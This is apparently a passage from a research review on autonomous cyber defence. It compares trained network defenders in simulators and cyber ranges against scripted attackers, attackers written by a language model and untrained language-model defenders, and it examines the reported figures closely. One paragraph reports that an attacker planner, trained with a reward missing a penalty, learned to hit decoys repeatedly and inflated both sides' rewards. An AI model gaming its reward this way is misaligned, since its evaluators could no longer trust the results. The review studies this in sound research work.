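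The preference for controlled machines matters because an attacker can disrupt the same machine repeatedly. Suppose the attacker knows 20 machines, has root access on two of them and has searched their subnets. The official script picks one of those two 10% of the time and then disrupts it half the time, so 5% of its choices are disruptions. Wrecker picks one of the two 64% of the time and then disrupts it 55% of the time, so about 35% of its choices are disruptions.

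Rice and colleagues also built intermediate attackers, which separate the two changes:

| Attacker | Weight on machines with root access | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Official script | No preference | −187 |
| Wrecker's probabilities only | No preference | −317 |
| Both changes | 4% | −325 |
| Both changes | 16% | −539 |
| Both changes | 32% | −773 |
| Both changes | 48% | −928 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,116 |

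The new probabilities account for 129 of the 928 additional points lost, and the new targeting accounts for the other 799. Making the changes in the opposite order might give a different split, but checking this would require an attacker that combines the new targeting with the old probabilities, and none of these attackers does.

KEEP hardly changed its behaviour against Wrecker, carrying out 74 Restores per episode compared with 77 against the official script. Rice and colleagues also wrote a defender that knows which machines the attacker holds and restores them, each at most once in 30 steps. Against Wrecker, it used almost the same number of Restores as KEEP, but its score was about −275, calculated from the figures they report. KEEP's problem was therefore which machines it restored and when. The −275 shows that Wrecker can be contained, but not that a defender relying on alerts could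 do it, because no real defender has such complete information.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight other unfamiliar attackers, all hand-written variants of the script, and it did better against seven of them than against the official script. Six of the eight strongly favour machines in one of the deployed networks, and KEEP scored between −99 and −127 against those. It scored −100 against the one that concentrates on operational zone A, even though a disruption there during mission A has the largest penalty. These six were probably easier to defend against because they try less often to gain root access outside their target zone and sometimes abandon machines there, losing footholds they need to reach it. KEEP has therefore not simply memorised the official script's habits, but it fails against an attacker that keeps returning to the machines where it can do damage.

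### Trident: a language model writes the attacker

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, automated the search for such attackers. Their system uses three language models, and only the second one learns:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack.
2. A planner, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, reads the summary and writes a strategy.
3. A coder turns the strategy into a Python program. In CAGE 4, the program replaces the official script's probabilities, its target priorities and its handling of new observations. If the code crashes, the coder has up to three attempts to fix it.
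4. The program attacks the defender for a whole episode, and the resulting log determines the planner's reward.

The planner earns 0.3 points for each machine on which the attack gains root access, 0.2 for each disruption, and less for user access and scans. It loses points for failed exploits, invalid actions and code that does not run. For each summary it writes eight strategies, and training favours those that did better than the rest of the group. If strategy $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

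$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

A strategy that earns 12 points in a group with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 has an advantage of +2, so the planner becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reward does not include the defender's score, but the two were strongly negatively correlated in CAGE 4 (−0.87 to −0.94).

Masukawa and colleagues froze each defender's policy and trained a separate planner against it. The attacker therefore adapts between episodes, but within an episode it still follows a script tailored to that defender. By the reported checkpoint, each CAGE 4 planner had used 1.2 million simulator steps, or 2,400 full episodes.

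The comparison covers four CAGE 4 defenders and one in Cyberwheel, on a network of 15 machines. KEEP here is a retrained copy. HMARL3 is H-MARL Expert, and HMARL4 is another version of H-MARL. MARL is a team of PPO defenders that each learn only from their own observations. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

| Attacker | KEEP | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | Cyberwheel defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
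| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| The same, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |
| Reported loss, script to Trident | 930% | 541% | 138% | 903% | 99% |

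### What a 628% loss means

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average performance loss of 628%. A positive score that falls by 100% reaches zero, but in CAGE 4 zero is the best possible score and there is much further to fall. The percentage is the additional loss divided by the original loss:

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{script}} - S_{\text{new}}}{|S_{\text{script}}|}$$

For KEEP, this is 1,881 divided by 202, or 930%, so it lost about ten times as many points as before. An average of 628% means a little over seven times as many.

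The 628% average gives every defender's percentage equal weight, whatever its starting score. HMARL4 has the smallest percentage, 138%, mainly because it was already losing 941 points against the scripted attacker. Its score fell by another 1,301 points against Trident, while HMARL3's fell by only 717, yet HMARL3's percentage is four times as high. Averaging the scores before calculating the percentage gives a fall from −362 to −1,723, or 376%. The 628% figure does not describe any of the defenders well, although they all did much worse against Trident by either measure.

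The 99% figure for Cyberwheel is on a different scale, because the defender there has a positive score and earns points when the attacker falls for decoys. One of Trident's generated programs gives up on a machine after repeated failures, which helps it avoid decoys. A defender can therefore lose nearly all its points without losing nearly all its machines.

Decoys also caused problems in training. Cyberwheel's own reward gives the attacker points for hitting a decoy and the defender points for fooling the attacker. When Masukawa and colleagues left out a penalty for hitting decoys, the planner learned to attack them repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose. An attacker trained with such a reward would have made the defender look strong.

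### Attackers that did less damage than the script

Three of the alternative attackers did less damage to HMARL4 than the script did. Against the PPO attacker, HMARL4 lost 315 points, about a third of its loss to the script. The results for GPT-4o and for the 7B planner told to reason step by step are less certain, because their scores had standard deviations of 197 and 172 points across three runs.

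In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker had more than three times as much simulator experience as Trident. But it chose individual actions from a large list with no mask to exclude invalid ones, and received a small penalty each time it picked an invalid action. Similar penalties had discouraged an attacker from moving at all in the CyberBattleSim experiments by Kunz and colleagues. The PPO attacker's weak results in CAGE 4 may therefore reflect poor training more than any limit on learned attackers. In Cyberwheel, PPO did slightly more damage than Trident.

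GPT-4o's results are weak evidence about larger language models in general, because it dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and because Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the 7B planner. The figures for the untrained language models leave out episodes in which the code failed, which makes those models look better, while Trident's figures include such failures.

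The hand-written Wrecker exposed H-MARL Expert's weakness without a trained language model, lowering the defender's score to −843, or −883 on average over six evaluations. Trident lowered it to −850. Both attackers favour machines they already control. In one published example, Trident's code gives machines with root access three times the weight of newly discovered ones. Trident did almost twice as much damage as Wrecker against KEEP, although the two groups tested different copies of KEEP.

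These defenders could do worse than Trident's figures show. Masukawa and colleagues also trained three planners against HMARL3 without the coder's repair attempts. Two did less damage than the full system, but the third lowered the defender's score to −1,358.

### Learned attackers against language models

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers that choose their actions during the episode. Each attacker has a planner, which sets a goal such as a tactic and a target zone, and an executor, which picks the actions. One kind of attacker uses PPO to train both parts, while the other uses language models for both without training them for the task.

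The frozen defenders were H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 and hierarchical learned defenders in Cyberwheel. Shaikh and colleagues ran each of six attackers for 200 episodes in each of three settings, 3,600 episodes in total. An attack counted as successful if it disrupted at least one machine or degraded its services. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

| Attacker | CAGE 4 | Cyberwheel, 100 machines | Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines |
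|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, new goal every ten steps | 68.5 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO, new goal also after the defender reacts | 72.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| PPO, learns when to set a new goal | 78.5 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss (120B planner, 20B executor) | 2.0 | 33.5 | 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec (8B, specialised in security) | 18.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepHat (7B, specialised in security) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In CAGE 4, the best learned attacker succeeded in 78.5% of episodes, compared with 18.0% for the best language model. The order reversed on the largest network, where the language model Foundation-Sec succeeded in 55.0% of episodes and the learned attackers in none. On the 100-machine network, one learned attacker matched Foundation-Sec.

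Every attacker broke into at least one machine in every episode, so they differed in how far they got afterwards. In CAGE 4, gpt-oss gained root access to at least one machine in every episode but disrupted a machine in only 2% of them. Some of its orders may never have run, since the simulator drops any that arrive while an earlier action is still running, and the paper does not say whether the executors waited. On the largest Cyberwheel network, the learned attackers gained root access in at most 3.5% of episodes, while Foundation-Sec did so in 91%. Root access was therefore possible on that network, and the learned attackers had failed to learn how to gain it.

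Size alone may not explain the reversal. The 1,010-machine network has no connections between subnets, so an attacker can never leave the subnet where it starts. The experiment on that network also used a different defender and longer episodes. Shaikh and colleagues recommend language-model attackers for large networks where the reward does not train the attacker to gain root access, but one such network is weak evidence for a general rule.

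The two-level design did not explain the learned attackers' success in CAGE 4 either. When Shaikh and colleagues scrambled the planner's goals, the executor took exactly the same number of each kind of action. The ten-point spread among the three learned attackers came from differences between their separately trained executors, not from better plans.

The experiment has no baseline for judging defenders, because none of its 18 combinations uses the official script. The 78.5% success rate shows that a learned attacker can usually get past H-MARL Expert at least once in 500 steps, but it doesn't show that H-MARL Expert does worse against learned attackers than against the script. The ACDZero paper reports that the script averages 2.45 disruptions per episode against KEEP, so the script might also succeed in most episodes by this lenient measure.

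### The defenders never trained for this

These experiments are arguably unfair to the defenders. KEEP and H-MARL Expert learned to beat one known attacker, as the contest required, and training does not reward a program for handling behaviour that never appears in it. Trident could also attack an exact, unchanging copy of the defender thousands of times, which few intruders could do.

The second point applies somewhat to Trident but very little to Wrecker, which Rice and colleagues specified by hand without automated search. Wrecker uses only actions that were already in KEEP's training, but in different proportions. An organisation cannot choose how its attackers behave, so a defender that works only when those proportions stay the same is not ready for use, however reasonable its training was.

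Poor results from a policy trained on one script do not show that reinforcement learning cannot produce a robust defender. Rice and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training KEEP against the new attacker, Wrecker. They continued training from KEEP's released weights in three separate runs and evaluated each resulting policy three times. Wrecker had added 928 points to KEEP's loss, and the three policies regained an average of 26, 72 and 109 points. Against the intermediate attacker with a 32% preference for controlled machines, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124.

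More training against the right attacker therefore did not quickly fix the problem. But these runs started from a policy already fitted to the official script, and they kept the original learning rates. Training from scratch against Wrecker, or against a varied set of attackers, might work much better.

### Training both sides together

Training against one new attacker could produce a defender fitted only to that attacker. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) demonstrated this problem early, when a defender trained against a fixed attacker learned its pattern and defended wherever the next attack was likely. In self-play, the attacker also learns, so a defence that relies on one attack pattern stops working once the attacker changes tactics.

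CybORG, Cyberwheel and the multi-agent version of CyberBattleSim all let both the attacker and the defender learn, according to the survey of simulators in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026).

The gains measured so far are small or uncertain. Kunz and colleagues' experiment in CyberBattleSim left it unclear whether joint training produces a better defender than training against random attacks.

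Progress is hard to measure when both sides are changing, since a defender's score can fall just because its opponent has improved. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 so that attackers and defenders can evolve together. It compares each side's peak performance under joint training with its peak when only that side is trained.

NetForge RL includes a tournament that rates all attackers and defenders on one scale using Elo, the chess rating system. The defender's score in each match is the share of time that the network's services stayed up. In Jankowski's tests of scripted attackers, one compromised 2.3 machines on average and reduced that share to 90.4%, which would still give the defender 0.904 of a win. Another compromised nothing because it never scanned its targets, which the simulator requires before an exploit can work. A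 defender could earn a high rating against such opponents without defending well. Jankowski presents the tournament as a working demonstration and reports no gain in robustness from self-play.

A more systematic approach, called double oracle, keeps a pool of policies for each side. Suppose the pools hold two defenders and two attackers, with these invented scores:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
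| Defender 1 | −100 | −900 |
| Defender 2 | −500 | −300 |

An attacker that knew which defender it faced could reduce Defender 1's score to −900 or Defender 2's to −500. If the network's owner instead picks at random, using Defender 1 20% of the time and Defender 2 80% of the time, the average score is −420 against either attacker. This equilibrium mixture gives the best average the owner can guarantee with these two defenders. The method then trains a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, adds both to the pools, and repeats. If the new attacker lowers the defenders' average to −600, the mixture's measured exploitability is 180 points. Training can stop when new policies no longer improve on the old ones.

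Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, applied this method to cyber defence. They describe it as computationally demanding, since every round requires new training on both sides. To speed it up, they added a reward for reaching more promising states, in a way that does not change which policy is best. They also let several learning methods contribute new policies in each round. A poster by Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) reports that a framework of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems made its defenders less exploitable, and illustrates this with a table of PrimAITE scores.

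Evaluation adds to the computing time. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairings, and running each pairing for 100 episodes of 500 steps takes five million steps. The full version of NetForge RL would need almost ten hours to run them on one laptop-class processor, not counting training.

Measured exploitability also depends on how strong the new attackers are. In Masukawa and colleagues' experiments, KEEP's loss rose by only 109 points against a PPO attacker trained specifically against it, but by 1,881 against Trident. A test with the PPO attacker alone would have made KEEP look fairly robust.

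## Transfer to other simulators, emulated networks and cyber ranges

A policy trained in a gym can run in another environment only if something supplies the kind of observations it was trained on and carries out its actions. On a real network, this requires software that converts logs into the policy's input and its output into commands. The policy may still fail because simulated and real networks differ. Few trials have tested such transfers, and several of the best known used attacking agents rather than defending ones.

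### Emulators paired with gyms

CybORG's original design included an emulator, which Standen and colleagues used for a first test of transfer. They ran 21 attackers ten times each in the emulator. Each attacker had been trained in the simulator to gain full control of a Windows server on a three-machine network with no defender. The attackers succeeded in 139 of the 210 emulator runs, or 66%.

Almost half of the attackers succeeded every time. Four never succeeded and account for 40 of the 71 failures, while the other 17 succeeded 82% of the time. Real exploits sometimes fail by chance, but an attacker that fails ten times out of ten has probably learned a quirk of the simulator, like the attacker that skipped a routing step. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the overall 66% success rate as evidence of a gap facing autonomous defence, but doesn't mention that the policies were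 attackers.

CyGIL's developers worked in the opposite direction, building the emulator first and then automatically generating the simulator from data recorded there. According to *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), policies trained in the generated simulator can return to the emulator for further training and testing. Adding an action or vulnerability doesn't require rewriting the simulator by hand, but the emulator must first produce data about it. The paper calls the system preliminary and lists reducing the amount of data needed as a next step.

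Like NASim, NASimEmu trains attackers. It adds an emulator to NASim and controls both through the same interface. Hicks and colleagues recommend this design because developers can check simulated attacks against real ones. Cyberwheel also has an emulator, but in the first experiments by Oesch and colleagues, the defender placed decoys only in simulation.

### Moving attackers between simulators

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in Cyberwheel with PPO and ran them without retraining in two other simulators, CyberBattleSim and NetSecGame. In NetSecGame, an attacker has to explore a network before it can do any damage.

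Each simulator describes a network in its own way, so Saika and colleagues wrote two translations. The first converts the target simulator's observation into a list of machines, showing how far the attack on each has progressed, whether the attacker can reach it, whether the attacker is already there and whether it is the goal. The second converts the policy's choice of machine into a command. If the next stage is exploitation, for example, the command exploits a service in NetSecGame but connects to the machine in CyberBattleSim.

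Lists with the same layout can still contain very different typical values, because the networks differ in size and attackers progress through them at different speeds. Saika and colleagues therefore also trained an encoder, a small neural network that rewrites the lists so that a second neural network cannot identify which simulator they came from. Training the encoder requires only recordings of random play in both simulators. The Cyberwheel figures below come from the NetSecGame experiment.

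| Attacker | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
| Lists padded to the same length, no translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The encoder did not help in NetSecGame, where Saika and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each of three random seeds. They credit the encoder with shrinking the performance drop between Cyberwheel and NetSecGame by 70%, but the drop shrank because the attacker became much worse in Cyberwheel. The encoder did help in CyberBattleSim, where the attacker did nothing without it, but that result comes from 20 episodes on a simple chain of machines.

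Saika and colleagues also used NASim's emulation mode, in which Metasploit attacks real services, but their published result compares only how often attackers used each type of action. On a measure where 0 means identical frequencies, the transferred attackers differed from one native to NASim by 0.085 and 0.087, compared with 0.111 for an untranslated Cyberwheel attacker. An attacker can scan and exploit in the right proportions and still fail, for example by attacking the wrong machines. The full emulator tests are still to come, and Saika and colleagues expect mismatched exploit versions and delayed results to cause problems.

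### Defenders in a Swedish cyber range

A cyber range is a network, usually of virtual machines, built for security exercises and tests. The most informative trial of learned defenders took place in Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range. Earlier, *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) had predicted that a defender trained in a simulator would perform differently on real alerts, but left measuring the difference to future work. Nyberg and colleagues still considered such a test a major project with little precedent when they presented the MAL Simulator.

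In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues tested autonomous incident response agents on a network of 37 virtual machines. The network handled salaries, maintenance records and orders for spare parts, and simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged in remotely. Nyberg and colleagues found earlier studies that had trained and tested defenders directly on virtual machines, but the networks in those studies all had fewer than ten machines.

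Two defenders trained in the MAL Simulator for 2 million steps each, with the attacker's behaviour, its entry point and the network's layout varying between episodes. One defender trained with accurate alerts, and the other with false-alert and missed-alert rates of 1% each. Neither trained on the range.

The attacker was Lore, a tool that chooses its attacks automatically. Its "Guided" configuration took the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "Exploratory" configuration chose machines more randomly and had more kinds of attack available. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each type of defender. Five people with experience analysing logs also did the task, using the same defensive actions.

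### How an alert becomes a command

The policy never reads a log or logs in to a machine. Between it and the range is a translation layer, which works as follows:

1. Before an episode, a program on each machine lists its user accounts and network interfaces. The translation layer combines these lists into a model of the network. The lists don't include vulnerabilities, so the layer assumes that every machine has one.
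2. During the episode, the monitoring software Wazuh compares the machines' logs with a large set of rules and raises an alert whenever one matches.
3. Every 30 seconds, the layer collects the new alerts. A hand-written table matches them to 11 kinds of attack step, such as an attempt to connect to a machine. An alert that doesn't identify a machine, account or address is no use.
4. The layer adds each attack step to a database of what has happened so far. A graph neural network reads the database and gives every possible action a probability, and the layer selects the most probable.
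5. Unless the choice is to wait, the layer sends a command through Wazuh. The command either shuts a machine down or blocks traffic between it and the other subnets. The database then records the action as done.

Much of this went wrong at some point, and Nyberg and colleagues published a list of the failures. They had built the table in step 3 from a week of alerts and matched almost everything to avoid missing attacks, so ordinary work often looked like an attack. In test runs without an attacker, each kind of attack step had on average a 1.7% chance of a false alert per time step, or 3.3% with simulated employees present. Both rates are higher than the noise in training. Because of a technical error, one attack step, a connection to another subnet, never matched any event, so the defenders could not see it.

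Commands were unreliable too. Some never ran because Wazuh's queues were full, but the database recorded them as successful. Checking whether a shutdown command worked is difficult because a machine that has shut down cannot send confirmation. The first version of the blocking command also cut the machine's connection to the monitoring server, so a defender that isolated a machine could no longer monitor it. An action that removed user accounts broke machines because the account Lore took over was usually root. The simulated employees switched their computers back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

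The range also differed from the simulator in an unplanned way. Lore's entry machine was supposed to run Wazuh's monitoring program but did not, so the defenders could not observe it or shut it down. In the simulator, a defender could block the attacker completely.

For several rounds, Lore was broken, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping its attacks. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that does nothing. After that, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to confirm that its attacks still worked.

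### When doing nothing was the better defence

Every machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, the defender lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine Lore controlled, the availability rating of each machine the defender had shut down, and half the availability rating of each machine it had isolated. An employee's computer had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defender lost 7 points a step if Lore controlled it and 5 if the defender had shut it down. The defender could not switch a machine back on, so with a step every 30 seconds, it would lose about 1,200 points for one needless shutdown at the start of an episode.

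The table gives the average number of points lost, so lower is better.

| Defender | Guided, no employees | Guided, with employees | Exploratory, no employees | Exploratory, with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts in training | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noise in training | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
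| People | Not tested | 2,956 | Not tested | 2,875 |

Against Guided, every automated defender did worse than doing nothing. With employees present, the noise-trained defender reduced the damage from the attack by 1,228 points, but its own shutdowns and blocks lost 4,157. Against Exploratory, which took over more machines, it prevented 7,843 points of damage and lost 5,565, so on average it was better than no defender. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745 points.

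The result depends on a judgement about how much an attack matters relative to an outage. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that damage from Guided would have to count for roughly 30% more before any of their defenders was worth using. Their averages support this for episodes without employees, but with employees the damage would have to count for about 3.4 times as much.

The paper's abstract describes the learned defenders as more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, but this is true only of the noise-trained defender, which did better than the rule in all four conditions. The other learned defender did worse than the rule in every condition. The rule was also a weak baseline because it reacted to every alert. A version that waited for a second alert would have been an obvious improvement to test.

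Training with noise cut the learned defender's losses against Guided with employees present from 13,205 points to 5,812. This is the best evidence so far that changing a simulator can improve a defender's performance outside it. The test appears to compare only one trained policy of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck in training, but the noise-trained defender also led in the other three conditions.

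People did far better than any program against Exploratory. They lost only 1,069 points, because they were good at recognising false alarms. But only two people faced Exploratory, and the three who faced Guided did about as well as a defender that does nothing.

All of this happened on one network. The researchers sometimes removed up to three machines from it, with no significant effect. *ARENA* (2026) argues that measuring transfer requires keeping the attacker the same and changing its environment, not just running real attack techniques. The Swedish trial measured transfer only from one simulator to one range. Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

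### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

Dstl's research programme attempted a similar transfer with military networks. It trained defenders in the simulator PrimAITE for use in PalisAIDE, a virtual cyber range in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The defence company QinetiQ developed both environments and ARCHON, a translation layer with wrappers for each. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), ARCHON lets defenders run in either environment with minimal additional effort.

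QinetiQ evaluated the defenders, which three other companies had trained. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, the evaluators first compared the defenders in PrimAITE and then tested only the best one in PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker, various users and four mission objectives. The evaluators measured how well the missions succeeded, including in episodes with a defender but no attack. Those episodes would expose a defender that does more harm than good, which was the main problem in the Swedish range.

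QinetiQ found that configuration differences between the two environments affected the defender, and that more varied training could make it more robust. It doesn't report scores or the number of runs, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance the defender lost in the move. Hicks and colleagues, citing a 2025 conference paper on the work, say it had some success but posed a significant engineering challenge. The newsletter's claim of "minimal additional effort" probably applies only after someone has built and debugged the wrappers.

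Another project in the programme tried to reduce the need for translation. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) presents CAESAR, a simulator and emulator designed around the commands of existing security products. The defender acts through Elastic's security software and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. Miles reports that agents train more than 1,000 times as fast in the simulator as on a real system. He also reports a first successful transfer of agents to the emulator, but again gives no scores.

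The programme also tried defenders on equipment closer to what the armed forces use. One team put a group of learned defenders on Dstl's replica of the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the demonstration a world first for a representative military control system. Another team installed a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system, and the newsletter reports that initial field trials showed successful integration, meaning that the agent's responses reached the equipment. Neither publication gives results that show whether the responses were the right ones.

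### Training on the emulated network itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoid transferring a defender from a simulator by training it on the same emulated network where they test it. The network has eight virtual machines with real services and exploitable flaws, along with simulated users. A server translates the defender's choices into operations on the network, so "isolate" changes the cloud's firewall settings and "disrupt" triggers a reboot. The server also condenses sensor data into a few numbers for each machine and sends them to the defender.

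Training is slow because the defender acts only once every five seconds, so a 100-step episode takes about eight minutes. Eight copies of the network running for three days can produce at most about 4,100 episodes, far fewer than most gym-trained defenders receive. FOE-Dreamer compensates by training the defender mostly on the predictions of a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the real network will respond.

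The table gives the average points lost after three days, over five training runs for each learned defender. The cautious attacker withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the bold one usually carries on.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| A simpler world model | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard algorithm without a world model | 102 | 76 |
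| Hand-written rule | 138 | 88 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

During training, the researchers taught FOE-Dreamer to predict the attacker's next action and target by giving it the correct answers, which Rainbow did not get. Nobody could supply those answers on a network under real attack. The simpler world model did not get them either and still did better than Rainbow, though by a smaller margin, so practising inside its own predictions was probably useful in itself.

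Du and Kiekintveld call their setting an operational network, but they define that as an emulation with real software and no real users or attackers. A company could train a defender this way only on a copy of its network, and would still have to transfer the defender to the original.

### A warning from the sensors

A translation layer is limited by the quality of the alerts it receives, which can deteriorate even when the attack doesn't change. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, using a gym at the defence company Thales. They trained a traffic classifier that labels each network connection as harmless or as one of four stages of an attack, but takes no defensive action.

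The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 on traffic like its training data. It was 0.82 when attacks were rarer, 0.83 on a longer recording, and 0.27 on a fourth set of traffic.

The score dropped because browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address the internal DNS server could not find. The repeated lookups made up about 90% of all connections. Attacks were nearly as common in this traffic as in the set where the classifier scored 0.82, so their rarity does not explain the drop. The attacks were also still recognisable, since a classifier trained on the fourth set scored at least 0.74 on it.

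Hürten and colleagues did not connect a defender to the classifier, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a defender's performance would drop. But a policy trained to rely on such a classifier would have started receiving bad information because of a browser setting.

### Use on production networks

None of these projects reports deploying a defender trained by reinforcement learning to a production network. The drone trials and the replica of the ship's system came closest. In April 2025, QinetiQ listed what was still needed before deployment: a way for the armed forces to decide whether a defender is acceptable, better cooperation with human operators, and tools for integrating defenders into military systems. A week later, Frazer-Nash claimed in its summary of the finished programme that the work had produced evidence that autonomous responses on real networks are feasible, along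 with a list of challenges for operational use. Armed forces and security companies have reasons to keep a deployment quiet, so one could exist without a public record.

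## Trials of language models as defenders in the gyms

A general language model can defend a simulated network without training in the gym because it has already learned much about network security from text. It only needs code that turns each observation into words and each reply into a command. Castro, Campbell and colleagues wrote such an interface for CAGE 4 (*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025).

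### From alerts to text and back

At every step, the interface sends the model two messages. The first, which is always the same, gives the model the role of a cybersecurity expert defending a network, defines the available actions and shows sample answers. It does not mention a game or a score. The second lists the current mission phase, the defender's last action and its status, any messages from teammates, and suspicious events. The model replies with an action and a reason. If the code cannot interpret the reply, the defender does nothing for that step.

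The definitions were necessary because, before the prompt explained Remove, the model assumed that the action disconnected a machine. Remove actually deletes malicious processes.

Castro and colleagues also had to define the 8-bit messages between defenders. In their protocol, the first five bits show which defenders' networks have been a source of malicious activity. The next two give the level of compromise in the sender's own network, from 00 for none to 11 for administrator access, and the last is 1 if the sender is busy with an action. For example, if defender 2 detects an attack from defender 0's network, has an intruder with user access in its own network and is busy, it broadcasts 10000101.

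Language models take less preparation than learned policies but are much slower to use. In the ACDZero experiments, KEEP's performance levelled off after about 40,000 training episodes, while a language model needs only a prompt. A two-episode test took 45 seconds with a team of KEEP defenders and 4,705 seconds with a team using GPT-4o-mini, the fastest language model in the trial. The GPT-4o-mini team took 4.7 seconds per step, while the contest's time limit allowed about 0.2 seconds.

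The simulator pauses until the defender answers, so a slow defender loses no points, but a live network keeps running. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) explain in *BlueSTAR* that raw security logs arrive faster than current models can process them. Their system handles familiar threats with fixed rules and uses a language model only for the rest. They tested it on two cyber ranges instead of a gym.

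### Untrained models in Cyberwheel

The best results so far come from Cyberwheel. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) divides the defender into a planner, which picks a subnet every five steps, and an executor, which acts in that subnet at every step. The executor can place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. A PPO policy or a language model can fill either role. The PPO policies were trained separately for each network size, while the language models had no training for the task.

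The opponent was Cyberwheel's scripted attacker, which tries to disrupt a server. Each cell of the table gives the average number of times the attacker moved to another machine per 100-step episode, followed by the average number of disruptions.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for both | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, PPO as executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
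| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B for both | 6.35 / 0.15 | 10.20 / 3.20 | 1.85 / 0.85 |
| Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B for both | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024, limited the attacker to about one move per episode on every network and prevented almost all disruptions. Qwen3-32B, from April 2025, did nearly as well with less than half the parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did not do well enough to replace a trained agent. Specialising in security did not reliably help, since Trendyol's security model did well on the smallest network and badly on the largest. All of these models are far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026.

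The figures don't measure the harm that a defender does to its own network. Cyberwheel's reward deducts 10 points for isolating a clean machine, but Doppalapudi and colleagues report neither the rewards nor the number of machines isolated. A model that cut off most of the network would score very well in this table. In the Swedish cyber range, needless shutdowns and blocks were the main reason that automated defenders often did worse than no defence. The comparison may also be unfair to PPO, which learned to avoid those penalties, because the figures don't count them.

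Another problem with the PPO baseline is that it probably comes from a different number of episodes than the language models' results, which would mean that the two sides did not face the same set of attacks. Doppalapudi and colleagues describe 20 episodes of 100 steps for every configuration, so each average should be a multiple of 0.05. The language models' averages all are, but the baseline's 5.32, 1.22 and 14.88 are not.

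The trial is therefore good evidence that an untrained language model can stop this scripted attacker, but weaker evidence that it defends better than a trained policy.

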